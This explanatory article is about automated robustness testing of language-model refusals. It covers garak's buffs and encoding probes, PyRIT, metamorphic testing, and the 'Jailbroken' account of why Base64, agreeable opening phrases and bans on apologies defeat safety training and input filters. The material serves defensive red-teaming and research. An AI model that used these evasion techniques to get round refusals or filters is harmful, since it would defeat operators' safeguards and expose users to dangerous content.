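# Prompt transformations for testing language model robustness: paraphrase, case change and encoding

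## What prompt transformations are and how they relate to fuzzing

A prompt transformation is an automatic change to the form of a prompt that should leave its request the same. Testers use these changes to learn whether a large language model, the type of text-generating system behind chat assistants, responds only to what a user asks or also to how the text looks. This matters most for requests that a model ought to decline. A developer who has confirmed that a model declines a dangerous request in plain English may still not know how it responds when the same request is reworded, put in lowercase or encoded.

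A harmless question shows the main kinds:

- plain: What is the capital of France?
- paraphrased: Which city is the French capital?
- lowercased: what is the capital of france?
- encoded in Base64: V2hhdCBpcyB0aGUgY2FwaXRhbCBvZiBGcmFuY2U/

Lowercasing changes two letters here and keeps the meaning, although it does lose information, since "Polish" and "polish" are spelled the same in lowercase. Base64 replaces all the visible text but loses nothing, because a decoder restores the original exactly. Paraphrase is the most likely to change the meaning. Rewording the question as "Where does the French government sit?" keeps the answer, Paris, but the same rewording for the Netherlands changes the answer from Amsterdam to The Hague. Faithfulness is the degree to which a transformed prompt still makes the original request, and a test result means little if faithfulness is low.

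### How Base64 works

Base64 lets arbitrary data travel through channels that accept only ordinary text characters. Josefsson (2006), in *The Base16, Base32, and Base64 Data Encodings*, sets out the standard procedure. Computers usually store an English letter as one byte, which is eight bits (binary digits). The encoder takes three bytes at a time, which makes 24 bits, and cuts them into four groups of six. Six bits can hold any number from 0 to 63, and the encoder looks each number up in a table of 64 characters: the capital letters, the small letters, the ten digits, the plus sign and the slash. The first three letters of the question go through like this:

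| Step | Result for "Wha" |
|---|---|
| Byte values | 87, 104, 97 |
| The same in bits | 01010111 01101000 01100001 |
| Cut into sixes | 010101 110110 100001 100001 |
| As numbers | 21, 54, 33, 33 |
| From the table | V, 2, h, h |

The whole question has 30 characters, counting spaces, so the encoder produces ten groups of four characters. If the number of bytes is not divisible by three, the encoder fills out the last group with zero bits and marks the gap with equals signs. For example, "Paris" has five bytes and becomes UGFyaXM=.

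Anyone who recognises Base64 can decode it with the public table, whereas encrypted text can be read only with a secret key. Josefsson warns that Base64 offers no "computational confidentiality", and that people have given away passwords by sharing encoded network logs, believing that the encoding protected them.

Capital and small letters stand for different numbers in the Base64 table ("V" is 21, "v" is 47), so the order of transformations matters. Lowercasing the question and then encoding it gives a string that decodes to readable text, but encoding it first and then lowercasing the result gives a string that decodes to garbage.

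### The parts of a safety test

Before a language model processes text, software splits it into tokens, which are chunks from a fixed vocabulary, often common words or fragments of rarer ones. The plain question splits mostly into whole words, while its Base64 form splits into short fragments that match no words. This is one reason the model may respond to the two differently.

Developers have two broad ways of stopping a model from helping with harmful requests. Refusal training teaches the model to decline them, while an input filter is a separate check that inspects the prompt before the model answers. A transformation can affect either. Encoded input is text rewritten in another symbol scheme, which the model must decode to understand. A filter that looks for certain phrases will not find them in encoded input unless it first normalises the input by converting it to one standard form.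 A tester who sees only the final response often cannot tell which safeguard let the request through.

*garak* (Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues, 2024) describes an open-source scanner, a tool that automates the testing. It is modelled on Nmap, which maps computer networks by sending packets and analysing the replies. In garak, a probe produces test prompts aimed at one kind of failure. The scanner sends them to the target, the model or application under test, through connecting code called a generator. A detector then decides whether the outputs show the failure, by looking for telltale words or running a trained classifier. Garak records each test prompt, the target's outputs and their scores as an attempt. A tester can also insert a "buff", a plugin that transforms the probe's prompts before they reach the target. The untransformed version of a test prompt is its baseline prompt.

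Many studies score responses with a judge, a language model that decides whether a response is harmful or complies with a request. They usually summarize the results as the attack success rate (ASR), the share of tests scored as failures. For example, *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) reports ASR as a percentage, with lower values meaning a safer model. The ASR depends heavily on whether each response or each prompt counts as a test. Suppose a tester sends 100 prompts five times each, and 20 of the prompts draw one harmful response each. The ASR is 4% if each response is a test (20 out of 500), but 20% if each prompt is a test and one harmful response makes it a failure.

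### Fuzzing in software testing

Derczynski and colleagues compare buffs to fuzzing, a technique in which testers feed a program large numbers of odd inputs to see whether it breaks. The name goes back to Barton Miller, who assigned fuzzing as a project in his graduate operating systems class at the University of Wisconsin in the autumn of 1988. The idea came after one of the researchers logged in to his workstation over a telephone line during a storm, and rain on the line added stray characters to whatever he typed. He was surprised that the noise crashed basic system programs.

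In *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities*, Miller, Fredriksen and So (1989) tested this systematically. They wrote a program that produced streams of up to 100,000 random characters, and fed these to 88 utilities across seven versions of UNIX. Between a quarter and a third of the utilities on each version crashed or hung. A utility passed if it ended normally, whatever it printed. The researchers acknowledged that this was a coarse notion of correctness, but it was easy to apply and nearly impossible to dispute. In 1995, Miller, Koski and colleagues repeated the work in *Fuzz Revisited* and found better reliability but still significant failure rates. The fourth study in the series, *An Empirical Study of the Robustness of MacOS Applications Using Random Testing* by Miller, Cooksey and Moore, still counted only crashes and hangs.

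Many programs reject purely random input at once. An image viewer, for example, may verify a checksum, a number computed from the file's contents, and discard any file where it is wrong, so random bytes never reach the code that draws the picture. Later fuzzers therefore aim for semi-valid inputs, which are regular enough to pass the first checks but unusual enough to cause failures deeper in the program. A common method is mutation, in which the fuzzer starts with valid files, known as seeds, and flips bits, swaps values or moves blocks of data. Some fuzzers also track which parts of the program each input reaches and keep mutating the inputs that reach new code.

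Prompt transformation resembles fuzzing, with a probe's prompts as the seeds and the buff as the mutator. An encoded question is also loosely semi-valid, because it is unusual text that a capable model may still understand. In both fuzzing and prompt testing, a long run without failures does not prove that no failing input exists.

But a fuzzer doesn't have to preserve anything about the original input. If a flipped bit turns a picture of a cat into noise and the viewer crashes, the tester has still found a bug. A prompt transformation that changes the request invalidates the test, because a model may properly answer the new request after refusing the old one.

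The analogy also fails because failures are harder to recognise in a language model. A model given odd text almost never crashes. It returns more text, and any fault lies in what that text says. Software testers face a milder form of this problem when a program corrupts its own memory but keeps running, so they build in sanitizers, extra checks that force a crash when something goes wrong internally. Detectors do a similar job for language models but are far less reliable. Derczynski and colleagues call recognising model failures a severely challenging open problem and note that keyword detectors catch only the signs that somebody has already listed.

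### Metamorphic testing as the missing rule

A test oracle is a rule that separates a pass from a failure. For programs with no practical oracle, *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) proposes deriving a new test from one that has apparently succeeded and checking whether the two results are consistent. One example in the paper is a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. In a large network, nobody can easily confirm that a route of length 34 is the shortest. But if every link runs both ways, the shortest distance from *a* to *c* must equal the distance from *c* to *a*, so the tester can swap the ends and run the program again. If the distances differ, the program has an error, although the tester still does not know the right answer. Matching distances do not prove the program correct, since it could be wrong in the same way twice.

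Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, state the general form. Let *f* be the system under test and *x*₁ and *x*₂ two inputs. A metamorphic relation is an implication:

Rᵢ(*x*₁, *x*₂) ⇒ Rₒ(*f*(*x*₁), *f*(*x*₂))

Whenever the input relation Rᵢ holds between the inputs, the output relation Rₒ should hold between the outputs. The tester takes a source input, transforms it into a follow-up input that satisfies Rᵢ, runs both and reports a failure if Rₒ does not hold. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) stresses that a relation defined once can be used to check any number of generated pairs without hand-labelled answers.

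For safety testing, Rᵢ is "both prompts make the same request" and Rₒ is "if the model refuses the baseline prompt, it also refuses the transformed one". Rₒ concerns only the model's decision, so the wording of its responses may differ, just as the route program may return a different path in the reverse direction as long as the distance matches. Without this test, testers assume that the relation holds. *Prompt Injection Evaluations* (2026) observes that calling a model safe because it refused one prompt assumes that it would still refuse after small changes of phrasing.

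The rule does not catch a model that complies with a harmful request in both its original and transformed forms, so testers still need a detector or judge to score each response individually. Applying the rule also requires judging whether the transformed prompt is still the same request and whether the response actually complies, and software cannot make either judgement perfectly.

Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, show how much test results can depend on those judgements. They took 97 prompts that a model should refuse and changed them by substituting words, adding or deleting modifiers, switching between first and third person, paraphrasing, and replacing one social group with another. The last of these changes the request itself, so it is not strictly a transformation. They then sent 1,836 of the changed prompts to both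 Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, each of which had refused more than 95% of the originals. Three automated judges, deciding by majority, flagged 312 cases in which a model refused the original and complied with the variant. Human reviewers then checked whether each variant kept the original intent and whether the model had really complied, and confirmed 19 cases.

That is a drop from 8.5% to about 0.5% of the 3,672 responses. Genuine failures were so rare that a fairly modest rate of error in the mutating and judging produced far more false failures than real ones. The 19 are still real counterexamples that tests with the original prompts alone would have missed. The study did not include case changes or encodings.

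### Safety invariance and ordinary accuracy

A property is invariant under a transformation if the transformation leaves it unchanged. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) defines safety robustness as a form of invariance, in which safe behaviour remains stable when the surface form of a prompt varies but its harmful intent stays fixed. Input filters can also be invariant. *MrGuard* (2025) scores them by the share of translated prompt pairs that receive the same safety label in both languages.

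Most metamorphic testing of language models has instead checked whether a model gives the same answer to an ordinary task. *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (2026) tests whether the output of reasoning agents stays stable when a problem's order, length or framing changes. Cho and colleagues collected 191 relations from earlier research and ran about 560,000 tests with 36 of them on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2, which are all now old models. On average, 18% of the tests reported a violation. The researchers checked 937 of these violations by hand and found that about 60% were genuine.

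Their catalogue also shows that changing letter case may not preserve a text's sentiment. Under one relation, reversing the case of every character in a review should leave its sentiment unchanged. Under another, putting only the nouns and adjectives in capitals should make the sentiment stronger, because readers take capitals as emphasis. These tests alter only the text that the model works on and keep the instruction fixed, whereas a scanner that encodes a whole prompt hides the instruction too.

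Encoding a prompt can affect accuracy and refusal differently. A model that cannot decode Base64 will fail to answer "Paris" to the encoded question, and it will also fail to help with an encoded harmful request, which a careless tester might credit to its safety training. A model that decodes fluently may keep all its accuracy but lose some of its refusals. Sending the harmless question in the same encoding helps distinguish these cases, because a model that answers "Paris" can at least read the encoding.

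## How a scanner applies transformations to its test prompts

A buff comes between the probe and the target, so it can work with nearly any of garak's probes. At the end of the run, the probe's detector looks for the same signs of failure whether or not a buff has altered the prompt.

### One prompt's path through garak

Suppose a tester switches on garak's Base64 buff and runs a toy probe with a single prompt, "What is the capital of France?", whose detector looks for the word "Paris". Garak calls a detector's positive finding a hit. Hits normally mark failures, so in this harmless example, answering the question counts as a failure.

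The code for a standard probe appears in garak's *Writing a Probe*, a guide for people who want to add probes to the scanner. With the detector's work added, a run goes like this:

1. The probe goes through its list of prompts and creates a numbered attempt for each. Here there is only one.
2. If the tester has loaded any buffs, the probe passes the whole list of attempts to a function called the buff hook and continues with whatever list comes back. The prompt is now V2hhdCBpcyB0aGUgY2FwaXRhbCBvZiBGcmFuY2U/.
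3. The probe sends every attempt on the new list to the target. The generator adds the target's responses to the attempt, five for each prompt by default.
4. The detector reads the responses and gives each a score between 0 and 1. The default threshold for a hit is 0.5.

According to garak's *Key Concepts and Classes*, an evaluator then converts the scores into passes and fails for each pair of probe and detector, and a harness coordinates the whole run.

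The encoding in step 2 can upset the scoring in step 4. Some detectors look for particular content, as the "Paris" detector does, while others look for the absence of a refusal. These are some replies that a target might give to the encoded question, and how an ideal detector of each type would score them:

| Reply | Looks for "Paris" | Looks for a missing refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Paris. | hit | hit |
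| UGFyaXM= ("Paris" in Base64) | no hit | hit |
| This looks like Base64. What should I do with it? | no hit | hit |
| I can't help with that. | no hit | no hit |

The third reply doesn't address the question, yet one detector counts it as safe and the other counts it as a failure. A buff that makes prompts hard to understand may therefore lower or raise the attack success rate, depending only on the probe's detector.

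A tester can catch such cases by reading the logs. Derczynski and colleagues describe a report file that records, on each line, a prompt, the probe and its settings, the target's outputs and the detector's results. Garak also writes a shorter "hitlog" of only the prompts and responses it scored as failures. The hitlog would include the puzzled reply if the detector flagged replies that lacked a refusal, but cases that a content detector missed appear only in the full report.

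The standard probe method calls the buff hook. Some probes need more complicated logic, such as choosing each prompt based on the target's last response. An author who replaces the standard method for such a probe has to keep the call to the hook, or buffs will have no effect on the probe.

### What a buff does before and after the target responds

Every buff has a method called transform, which takes one attempt and returns any number of new ones. Lowercasing produces one variant of a prompt, while a paraphraser may produce several, and each variant goes to the target as a separate test prompt. Garak's reference page for the base buff class advises developers to store the original attempt's identifier in the notes of each new attempt. Without it, a tester who finds a hit among hundreds of paraphrases has to work out which prompt it came from.

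Derczynski and colleagues define buffs to include changes to the model's generation settings, such as how much randomness it uses, with or without a change to the prompt. They also suggest that developers could wrap outside tools as buffs, including NL-Augmenter, a library of text transformations.

Some transformations need a second step after the target responds. If a buff translates the question about France into Estonian, the target may answer "Pariis", which a detector that searches for "Paris" will miss. A buff can therefore define a second method, untransform, which receives the attempt with its responses and processes them before scoring. A translation buff can use it to turn "Pariis" back into "Paris". A flag on the probe records whether any loaded buff needs this step.

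Of garak's built-in buffs, only the translation buff lists its own untransform method. The Base64 buff does not, so if a target answers in Base64, the detector receives encoded text.

### The six buffs in garak

Garak's reference documentation covers six buffs. The simplest, Lowercase, has no listed settings. It converts the whole prompt to lowercase, including any web addresses, program code and passwords, where case may matter.

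Two buffs paraphrase prompts by running a small language model on the tester's own machine, and garak marks both as English only. The first, Fast, uses a paraphraser built on T5, a family of text-to-text models. Its default settings suit an ordinary processor rather than a graphics card. It generates paraphrases with group beam search. Plain beam search builds a sentence word by word and keeps the few most probable beginnings at each step, which tends to yield near-identical sentences. The group version splits these candidates into groups and penalises a group for choosing the same words as the others, so the results differ more. Fast's defaults also allow the software to download and run code from an outside repository, which a security team may want to review first.

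The second paraphraser, PegasusT5, uses Pegasus, a model originally built for summarising. Its documentation gives two settings that affect how faithful its paraphrases are. The first is a maximum length of 60 tokens, or very roughly 45 English words. That is enough for the question about France, but some of garak's probes send prompts several paragraphs long, and a 60-token paraphrase can't include all of their content.

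The other setting is a temperature of 1.5. Temperature controls how often a model that picks its words at random chooses the less probable ones. If *p*ᵢ is the probability of word *i* at temperature 1, its probability at temperature *T* is

*p*ᵢ^(1/*T*) / Σⱼ *p*ⱼ^(1/*T*)

If there are only two candidate words, with probabilities of 90% and 10%, a temperature of 1.5 changes these to about 81% and 19%. The paraphrases become more varied, but they are also more likely to include a word that alters the request, such as "city" for "capital". If the software uses beam search without random sampling, the temperature has no effect.

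The Base64 buff encodes the prompt as in the example above. CharCode, as its name suggests, replaces characters with their numeric codes, so "What" becomes 87, 104, 97, 116. For each buff, garak's documentation lists only a transform method, with no template or setting for adding an instruction to decode the text. The target therefore probably receives only the encoded text and must infer that it should decode and answer it. A tester can see exactly what the target received by checking the prompt in the report file.

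Sending an encoded prompt with no explanation is a fair test of how the target model responds when a user pastes encoded text into a chat the same way, but it doesn't test refusal well because the model may not have understood the request.

The last buff, LRLBuff, translates prompts into low-resource languages, which have relatively little text available for training models. It sends each prompt to the commercial translation service DeepL, so garak requires a DeepL key for it. The buff also translates the target's response back, so translation errors can enter the test in both the prompt and the response.

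LRLBuff tests whether a change of language weakens the safeguards of a target that also understands English. The general language support described in garak's *Translation Support* instead lets an English probe test a target that uses another language, such as a customer service bot that works only in Japanese. The tester names the target's usual language and sets up a translator for each direction.

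### Settings that change the result

Garak applies no buffs unless the tester asks for them. In the October 2026 version, garak has deprecated the older --buffs option in favour of a single --spec option that selects both probes and buffs. A tester can also put the choice in a configuration file:

```
plugins:
  buff_spec: lowercase.Lowercase
  buffs_include_original_prompt: true
```

The second of these settings is false by default, so when a buff is switched on, garak sends only the transformed prompts. NVIDIA's *Configuration Schema*, which covers a platform that runs garak as a service, has the same default. A run like this can find failures, but it has no baseline to compare them with. If 10% of the responses to lowercased prompts are hits, the tester can't tell whether the lowercasing affected that rate.

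When the setting is on, Garak may combine results for originals and variants, because it reports one percentage for each probe. Suppose the originals draw no hits in 500 responses and the variants draw 250 in 2,500. The rate for the variants is 10%, but the combined rate is 250 out of 3,000, or 8.3%. The tester has to separate the two groups in the report file to compare them, which is easier if the buff stored the identifiers of the originals.

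Original prompts may also appear in a run that supposedly has none. adityasoni99's *Buffs (Fuzzers/Perturbations)*, a tutorial that a code-analysis tool generated from garak's source, includes a simplified copy of the Fast paraphraser. In that copy, the buff returns the unchanged prompt before the distinct paraphrases. A generated tutorial is weak evidence about the current code, but comparing the first few prompts in the report file with the probe's own list will show whether the run includes originals.

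A third setting, buff_max, limits the number of variants. It has no value by default, and garak's configuration guide describes it as an "upper bound on how many items a buff should return". Since a buff receives the probe's whole list of prompts, the limit could apply to the list rather than to each prompt. On that reading, a tester who sets it to 5 expecting five paraphrases per prompt would get five in total. A short trial run with two or three prompts would show which reading is correct.

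These settings also determine the cost. If a probe has *P* prompts, a buff returns *V* variants of each, and the tester wants *G* responses (generations) to every prompt, the number of responses is

*P* × (*V* + *b*) × *G*

where *b* is 1 if the run includes the originals and 0 if it does not. For 100 prompts, 5 variants and the default of 5 generations:

| Run | Prompts sent | Responses |
|---|---|---|
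| No buff | 100 | 500 |
| Variants only | 500 | 2,500 |
| Variants and originals | 600 | 3,000 |

Including the original prompts increases the number of responses by only a fifth here. For Lowercase, which returns a single variant, it doubles the number from 500 to 1,000.

If the target returns one response per call, the number of calls equals the number of responses. Some services can return all five responses to a prompt in one call, so the same runs take 100, 500 and 600 calls. Running calls in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't change the number of calls. Garak has a soft limit of 256 prompts for probes that can adjust their own size, but a probe builds its list before the buff multiplies it. A probe at that limit, with five variants per prompt and five responses per variant, would still produce 6,400 responses.

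### Why the order of transformations matters

The question about France shows what happens when a tester combines lowercasing and Base64 in either order:

| Steps | Text that the target receives | Result of ordinary decoding |
|---|---|---|
| Base64 only | V2hhdCBpcyB0aGUgY2FwaXRhbCBvZiBGcmFuY2U/ | What is the capital of France? |
| Lowercase, then Base64 | d2hhdCBpcyB0aGUgY2FwaXRhbCBvZiBmcmFuY2U/ | what is the capital of france? |
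| Base64, then lowercase | v2hhdcbpcyb0agugy2fwaxrhbcbvzibgcmfuy2u/ | unreadable bytes |

In the second row only two characters differ from the first, one for the W and one for the F. In the third row nearly every group of four characters decodes differently. The first group, v2hh, now decodes to byte 191 followed by "ha". No character can begin with that byte in the usual encoding for text. The next group, which used to decode to "t i", now gives "u" and two bytes that aren't English letters.

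A program could still repair the damage. Each of the 35 letters in the encoded question could originally have been uppercase or lowercase, which allows about 34 billion strings, but every group of four characters decodes independently and has at most 16 possible readings. The program could therefore go through the groups one by one and keep the readings that look like English. A language model might manage something similar by guessing, but a tester still can't treat the string as a faithful version of the question, since a wrong answer might only reflect a bad guess.

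Lowercasing a prompt that has already been converted to a list of character codes does nothing, because numbers have no case, so a tester who counted this as a new transformation would be running the same test twice. Paraphrasing has to come before any encoding, because an English paraphraser cannot sensibly rewrite a Base64 string. Paraphrasing after lowercasing may restore normal capitals.

A tester can list several buffs for one garak run, but the configuration guide does not specify whether each buff transforms the previous one's output. Derczynski and colleagues describe a buff as taking a probe's attempts and returning alternatives, which suggests that every buff starts from the original prompts. Anyone who needs transformations applied in a fixed sequence can write a single buff whose transform method applies them in that order.

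Even a single buff can make a test result misleading, because some of garak's probes encode text themselves and garak always applies the buff afterwards. By default garak runs every active probe, including one that asks the target to decode a Base64 string. If the tester adds the Lowercase buff to this scan, the instruction stays readable but the string no longer decodes to the hidden text. The target fails to produce that text, garak records no hit, and the target appears safer than it is. Lowercasing does not destroy the encoded text in some other probes of the same group. Hexadecimal means the same in either case, and Base32 uses no lowercase letters, so a reader can restore the capitals.

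Adding the Base64 buff to the same probe causes a different problem, because the buff encodes the whole prompt, including the instruction to decode and the string that is already in Base64. The target then has to decode twice, and the instruction for the second decoding is unreadable until the first is done.

### How encoding probes differ from encoding buffs

Encoding probes in garak have a narrower aim than buffs. Each probe encodes a short piece of text, the payload, and tries several ways of getting the target to decode and repeat it. The stated goal is to "make the model say an encoded payload". A buff transforms another probe's request and keeps that probe's detector, whereas an encoding probe has its own request, to decode the payload, and its own detector, which checks for the decoded text.

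When the payload is the harmless question "What is the capital of France?", the right answer to an encoding probe is the decoded question, not "Paris". Garak's main detector checks whether the response matches the payload. A second detector, DecodeApprox, gives credit for partial decoding and ignores letter case by default. It runs only if the tester turns on the extended detectors.

Counting correct decoding as a failure makes more sense when the payload can do damage simply by appearing in the output. If the payload is harmless, a hit shows little more than that the target can read the encoding. One optional set of payloads contains web code. The encoded version may pass an application's check for dangerous code in incoming text. If the model then decodes it and the application places the output on a web page, a visitor's browser may run it. Another set contains slurs, which an operator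 would not want a public chatbot to repeat. The probes' own defaults include both sets, but garak's core configuration overrides them and uses only a general set, so a tester who cares about web code has to select that set.

The module offers about 20 encodings, from Base64 and hexadecimal to Morse code, Braille and invisible Unicode characters. Most probes are active by default. The encodings are less varied than their number suggests, though. The Base64 probe lists four encoding functions, but two of them produce identical text. The third differs only in replacing the plus sign and slash with a hyphen and an underscore, which changes the last character of the encoded question about France. The fourth adds a line break at the end.

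Several of garak's encodings lose part of the prompt. Its version of the NATO phonetic alphabet, which spells "cat" as Charlie Alfa Tango, has no words for digits or punctuation, so "What is 15% of 80?" becomes the equivalent of "What is of". Morse code and Braille also lose any character that is missing from garak's tables. Leetspeak replaces letters with similar-looking digits at random, so two runs on the same target use different prompts.

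### Testing whether the target acts on decoded text

A newer group of encoding probes tests whether a model follows a harmful instruction, rather than just repeating it. These probes build on what *Writing a Probe* calls an IntentProbe. An intent is a type of behaviour that the tester wants to check for, and garak keeps a catalogue of intents, each with one or more short example texts called stubs. An ordinary probe usually ties one technique to one intent, whereas an IntentProbe applies one technique to every intent the tester selects.

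When such a probe starts, it looks up the selected intents, collects their stubs and turns each stub into one or more prompts. The encoding versions encode the stub and place it in a short wrapper containing the name of the encoding and an instruction to decode the text and do as it says. The probe labels each attempt with its intent. Garak then scores the response with the detector listed for that intent in a separate file.

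The three approaches treat the question about France as follows:

| | Base64 buff | Base64 probe | Base64 intent probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it encodes | the whole prompt of any probe | a payload | an intent's stub |
| Instruction to decode | none documented | yes | yes, and to follow the result |
| Reply that counts as a hit | "Paris", if the original probe looked for that | "What is the capital of France?" | "Paris" |
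| Active by default | no | yes | no |

The target is less likely to misinterpret the task with the intent version than with the bare buff. However, the wrapper is a second change to the prompt, and it also presents the hidden text as an official message. A model might comply because of that claim rather than the encoding, or it may be less likely to comply because the prompt asks it to follow hidden instructions.

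Quoted-printable encoding can help separate these effects. It is an email format that leaves ordinary English letters unchanged, so a plain English stub stays readable inside the wrapper. According to garak's documentation, this version measures the influence of the wrapper alone. If a target complied with 20% of the stubs in both quoted-printable and Base64, the Base64 encoding would have added nothing. If it complied with 2% in quoted-printable and 20% in Base64, the encoding would be a likelier cause than the wrapper.

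Garak's developers want both intent probes and buffs to separate a technique from the failure it might cause, so that testers can combine techniques and failures freely. A buff transforms finished prompts, which may already contain a role-play scenario or some other trick. An intent probe starts from a short, plain stub, so fewer other things can affect the response.

### Similar designs in PyRIT and Augustus

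PyRIT, Microsoft's toolkit for testing AI systems, transforms text with converters. According to Microsoft's *pyrit.prompt_converter.Base64Converter*, the Base64 converter can also produce Base16, Base32 and two forms of Base85, so a report of PyRIT results needs to include the encoding setting as well as the converter's name.

PyRIT also has a ready-made test that imitates garak's encoding probes. Microsoft's *Garak Scenarios* lists 17 encodings for it. In Microsoft's *Source code for pyrit.scenario.scenarios.garak.encoding*, one converter encodes the text and another adds the request to decode it. Because the two are separate, a tester can also send encoded text without the request, as garak's Base64 buff appears to do. The ready-made test does not allow encodings to be combined, so they cannot be applied in the wrong order.

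Unlike garak's buffs, Microsoft's *pyrit.scenario.garak.Encoding* includes the baseline by default. Microsoft's documentation shows a sample run on GPT-4o, now an old model, using a single text from the set of slurs. The one baseline test succeeded, as did 18 of the 20 Base64 tests (90%). Because the run used only one text, it demonstrates the software but cannot be used to estimate how often GPT-4o decodes such material. According to the output, nobody had yet formally evaluated the scorer in that configuration.

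Augustus (2026), a scanner from the security company Praetorian, is closer to garak and uses the same terms: probes, generators, detectors and buffs. As in garak, the buffs transform a probe's prompts before they reach the target. They can encode or paraphrase a prompt, change its case, or translate it into a low-resource language. Augustus also has a kind of buff that garak lacks, which rewrites prompts as poetry in one of five forms. Rewriting a request as a poem changes much more than its surface, so a tester has more reason to check whether the request still means the same thing.

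Augustus lets a tester select buffs by pattern. The chaining example in its guide selects every encoding buff and every paraphrase buff, but the guide does not specify the order in which they run. If they ran in the order given in the command, the scanner would encode each prompt first and then ask a paraphraser to reword the Base64.

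## Why a changed form can change a model's response: theory and studies of model internals

A scanner can record that a model declines a request in plain text and answers it in Base64, but not why. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes the main explanation, mismatched generalisation. It also describes competing objectives, another cause that a tester can easily confuse with the first.

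### Mismatched generalisation

Developers first pretrain a chat model to predict the next token in a very large and varied collection of text. They then train it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, using far fewer and less varied examples. The model therefore has abilities from pretraining that refusal training did not cover. Mismatched generalisation occurs when a prompt relies on one of these abilities. The model can read the request and act on it, but the request does not resemble the ones it learned to refuse.

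Base64 is the clearest example in *Jailbroken*. Wei and colleagues think large models probably learn it during pretraining, well enough to follow Base64 instructions directly, but that refusal training probably contains no text as unnatural as this. The same reasoning applies to Morse code, leetspeak, Pig Latin, synonyms for sensitive words and translation into other languages. It also applies to prompts with no disguised wording, such as a plain request for an answer in an unusual format.

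Wei and colleagues tried encoding only the prompt, only the response, and both, and found that encoding both was by far the most effective. They concluded that what a model has already written in a response affects whether it goes on to refuse. A response that starts in Base64 does not look like the start of a normal refusal. Garak's Base64 buff encodes only the prompt, so it does not produce this effect unless the target replies in Base64.

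The evidence for the theory was indirect. The strongest models in the study, GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, were closed, so the researchers could not inspect their weights or training data. They used the theory to design new attacks that worked. This makes the theory useful for finding attacks, but an attack can work for reasons other than the one that inspired it. Wei and colleagues acknowledged this problem and called for studies of open models.

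### Competing objectives

Training rewards a chat model for continuing text plausibly, following instructions and refusing harmful requests. These goals are usually compatible, but a prompt can make them conflict. The resulting failures are called competing objectives.

One technique is to tell the model to begin its response with an enthusiastic phrase of agreement. The instruction looks harmless, so the model follows it. In ordinary text, refusals rarely follow such a phrase directly, so the most probable continuation is an answer. Another technique is to forbid apologies and words common in refusals. The exact wording matters in both. When Wei and colleagues changed the opening phrase to "Hello!", most of the effect disappeared, and when they reversed the rules about apologies, GPT-4 complied with none of the harmful prompts.

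Wei and colleagues trace the conflict to the training objective. For InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, the objective had roughly this form:

reward for the response − *β* × (distance from the pretrained model) + *γ* × (fit to pretraining text)

The reward reflects human preferences, including those about safety, and *β* and *γ* set the weights of the other terms. A refusal can have a higher reward than another response and still score lower on the full objective if it is very improbable under the pretrained model. Larger models and more data don't remove this trade-off, because it is part of the training objective.

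Under competing objectives, refusal training covers the request but another objective outweighs it, whereas under mismatched generalisation the training has little or no effect on the request. A bare Base64 prompt mainly tests for mismatched generalisation. Garak's intent probes could trigger both, because they wrap the encoded text in an instruction to decode and obey it. The strongest attacks in *Jailbroken* also combined the two, for example by adding an opening phrase and a ban on apologies to a Base64 prompt, so their success is weak evidence of how well Base64 works alone.

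### The gap between an input filter and the model

A separate input filter can fail for a simpler reason. It processes the text as it arrives, while the model responds to the meaning it recovers from that text. *Broken-Token* (2025) describes character-level changes as hiding a prompt's intent from safety filters while preserving its meaning for the model.

Replacing a phrase-matching filter with a language model doesn't necessarily stop encoded requests from getting through. Wei and colleagues point out that a model that cannot decode Base64 cannot flag a harmful request written in it. They argue for "safety-capability parity", meaning that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model they protect. Meeting this standard is expensive because the filter has to check every prompt, which gives operators good reason to keep it small. Human reviewers also have difficulty with encoded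 text unless they use a decoder.

This gap can exist even if the model's refusal training is perfect, and mismatched generalisation can occur in a system with no filter. A tester with access to the filter can send it the baseline prompt and the transformed prompt directly. If the filter blocks only the baseline prompt, the transformation has defeated it, regardless of how the model would have responded.

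### What each explanation predicts

Wei and colleagues did not make predictions for every transformation in a scanner, but their reasoning extends to them fairly naturally:

| Transformation | Mismatched generalisation | Competing objectives | Gap between filter and model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Little change if the new wording resembles ordinary requests, more if it uses rare words or styles | Change only if the new wording adds an instruction or a reason to comply | Filters that match phrases miss the request, while filters that read for meaning mostly catch it |
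| Case change | Little change for lowercase, which many people type anyway, and more for erratic capitals | No change | Only case-sensitive filters miss the request |
| Encoding | Fewer refusals if the model can decode the text | No change from the encoding, but a possible change from a wrapper around it | The filter misses the request unless it can decode the text |

The prediction for encoding depends on the model's ability. Let *d* be the probability that a model decodes a harmful prompt, and *r* the probability that it refuses once it has decoded it. The probability of a harmful answer is then

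*d* × (1 − *r*)

Three invented models show how this could play out:

| Model | *d* | *r* | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 2% | 50% | 1% |
| Stronger, with the same refusal training | 90% | 50% | 45% |
| Stronger, with refusal training that extends to encoded text | 95% | 98% | 1.9% |

A model that cannot decode a message cannot act on it, so greater ability may raise the risk before better refusal training lowers it. Tested alone, the weak model would look about as safe as the best one. The formula is a simplification because decoding can be partial. A model that recovers half the words may refuse because of the topic, or it may miss the word that made the request harmful.

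Wei and colleagues observed the first part of this pattern. GPT-3.5 Turbo could not follow Base64 instructions, even for a harmless control question. GPT-4 followed them but applied fewer safeguards than it did to plain text. Role-play prompts, which rely on competing objectives, worked much better on GPT-3.5 Turbo than on GPT-4, so a stronger model is not uniformly more or less vulnerable.

For an input filter, the difference in ability between the filter and the model matters most. Upgrading the model while keeping the old filter may widen this gap.

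### How models represent harm and refusal

Researchers can look inside open models for the point at which these failures happen. As a model processes a prompt, it computes a list of numbers, or vector, for every token at every layer. These vectors are its hidden states. To find a direction associated with harm, researchers average the hidden states for a set of harmful prompts and subtract the average for a set of harmless ones:

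*v* = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

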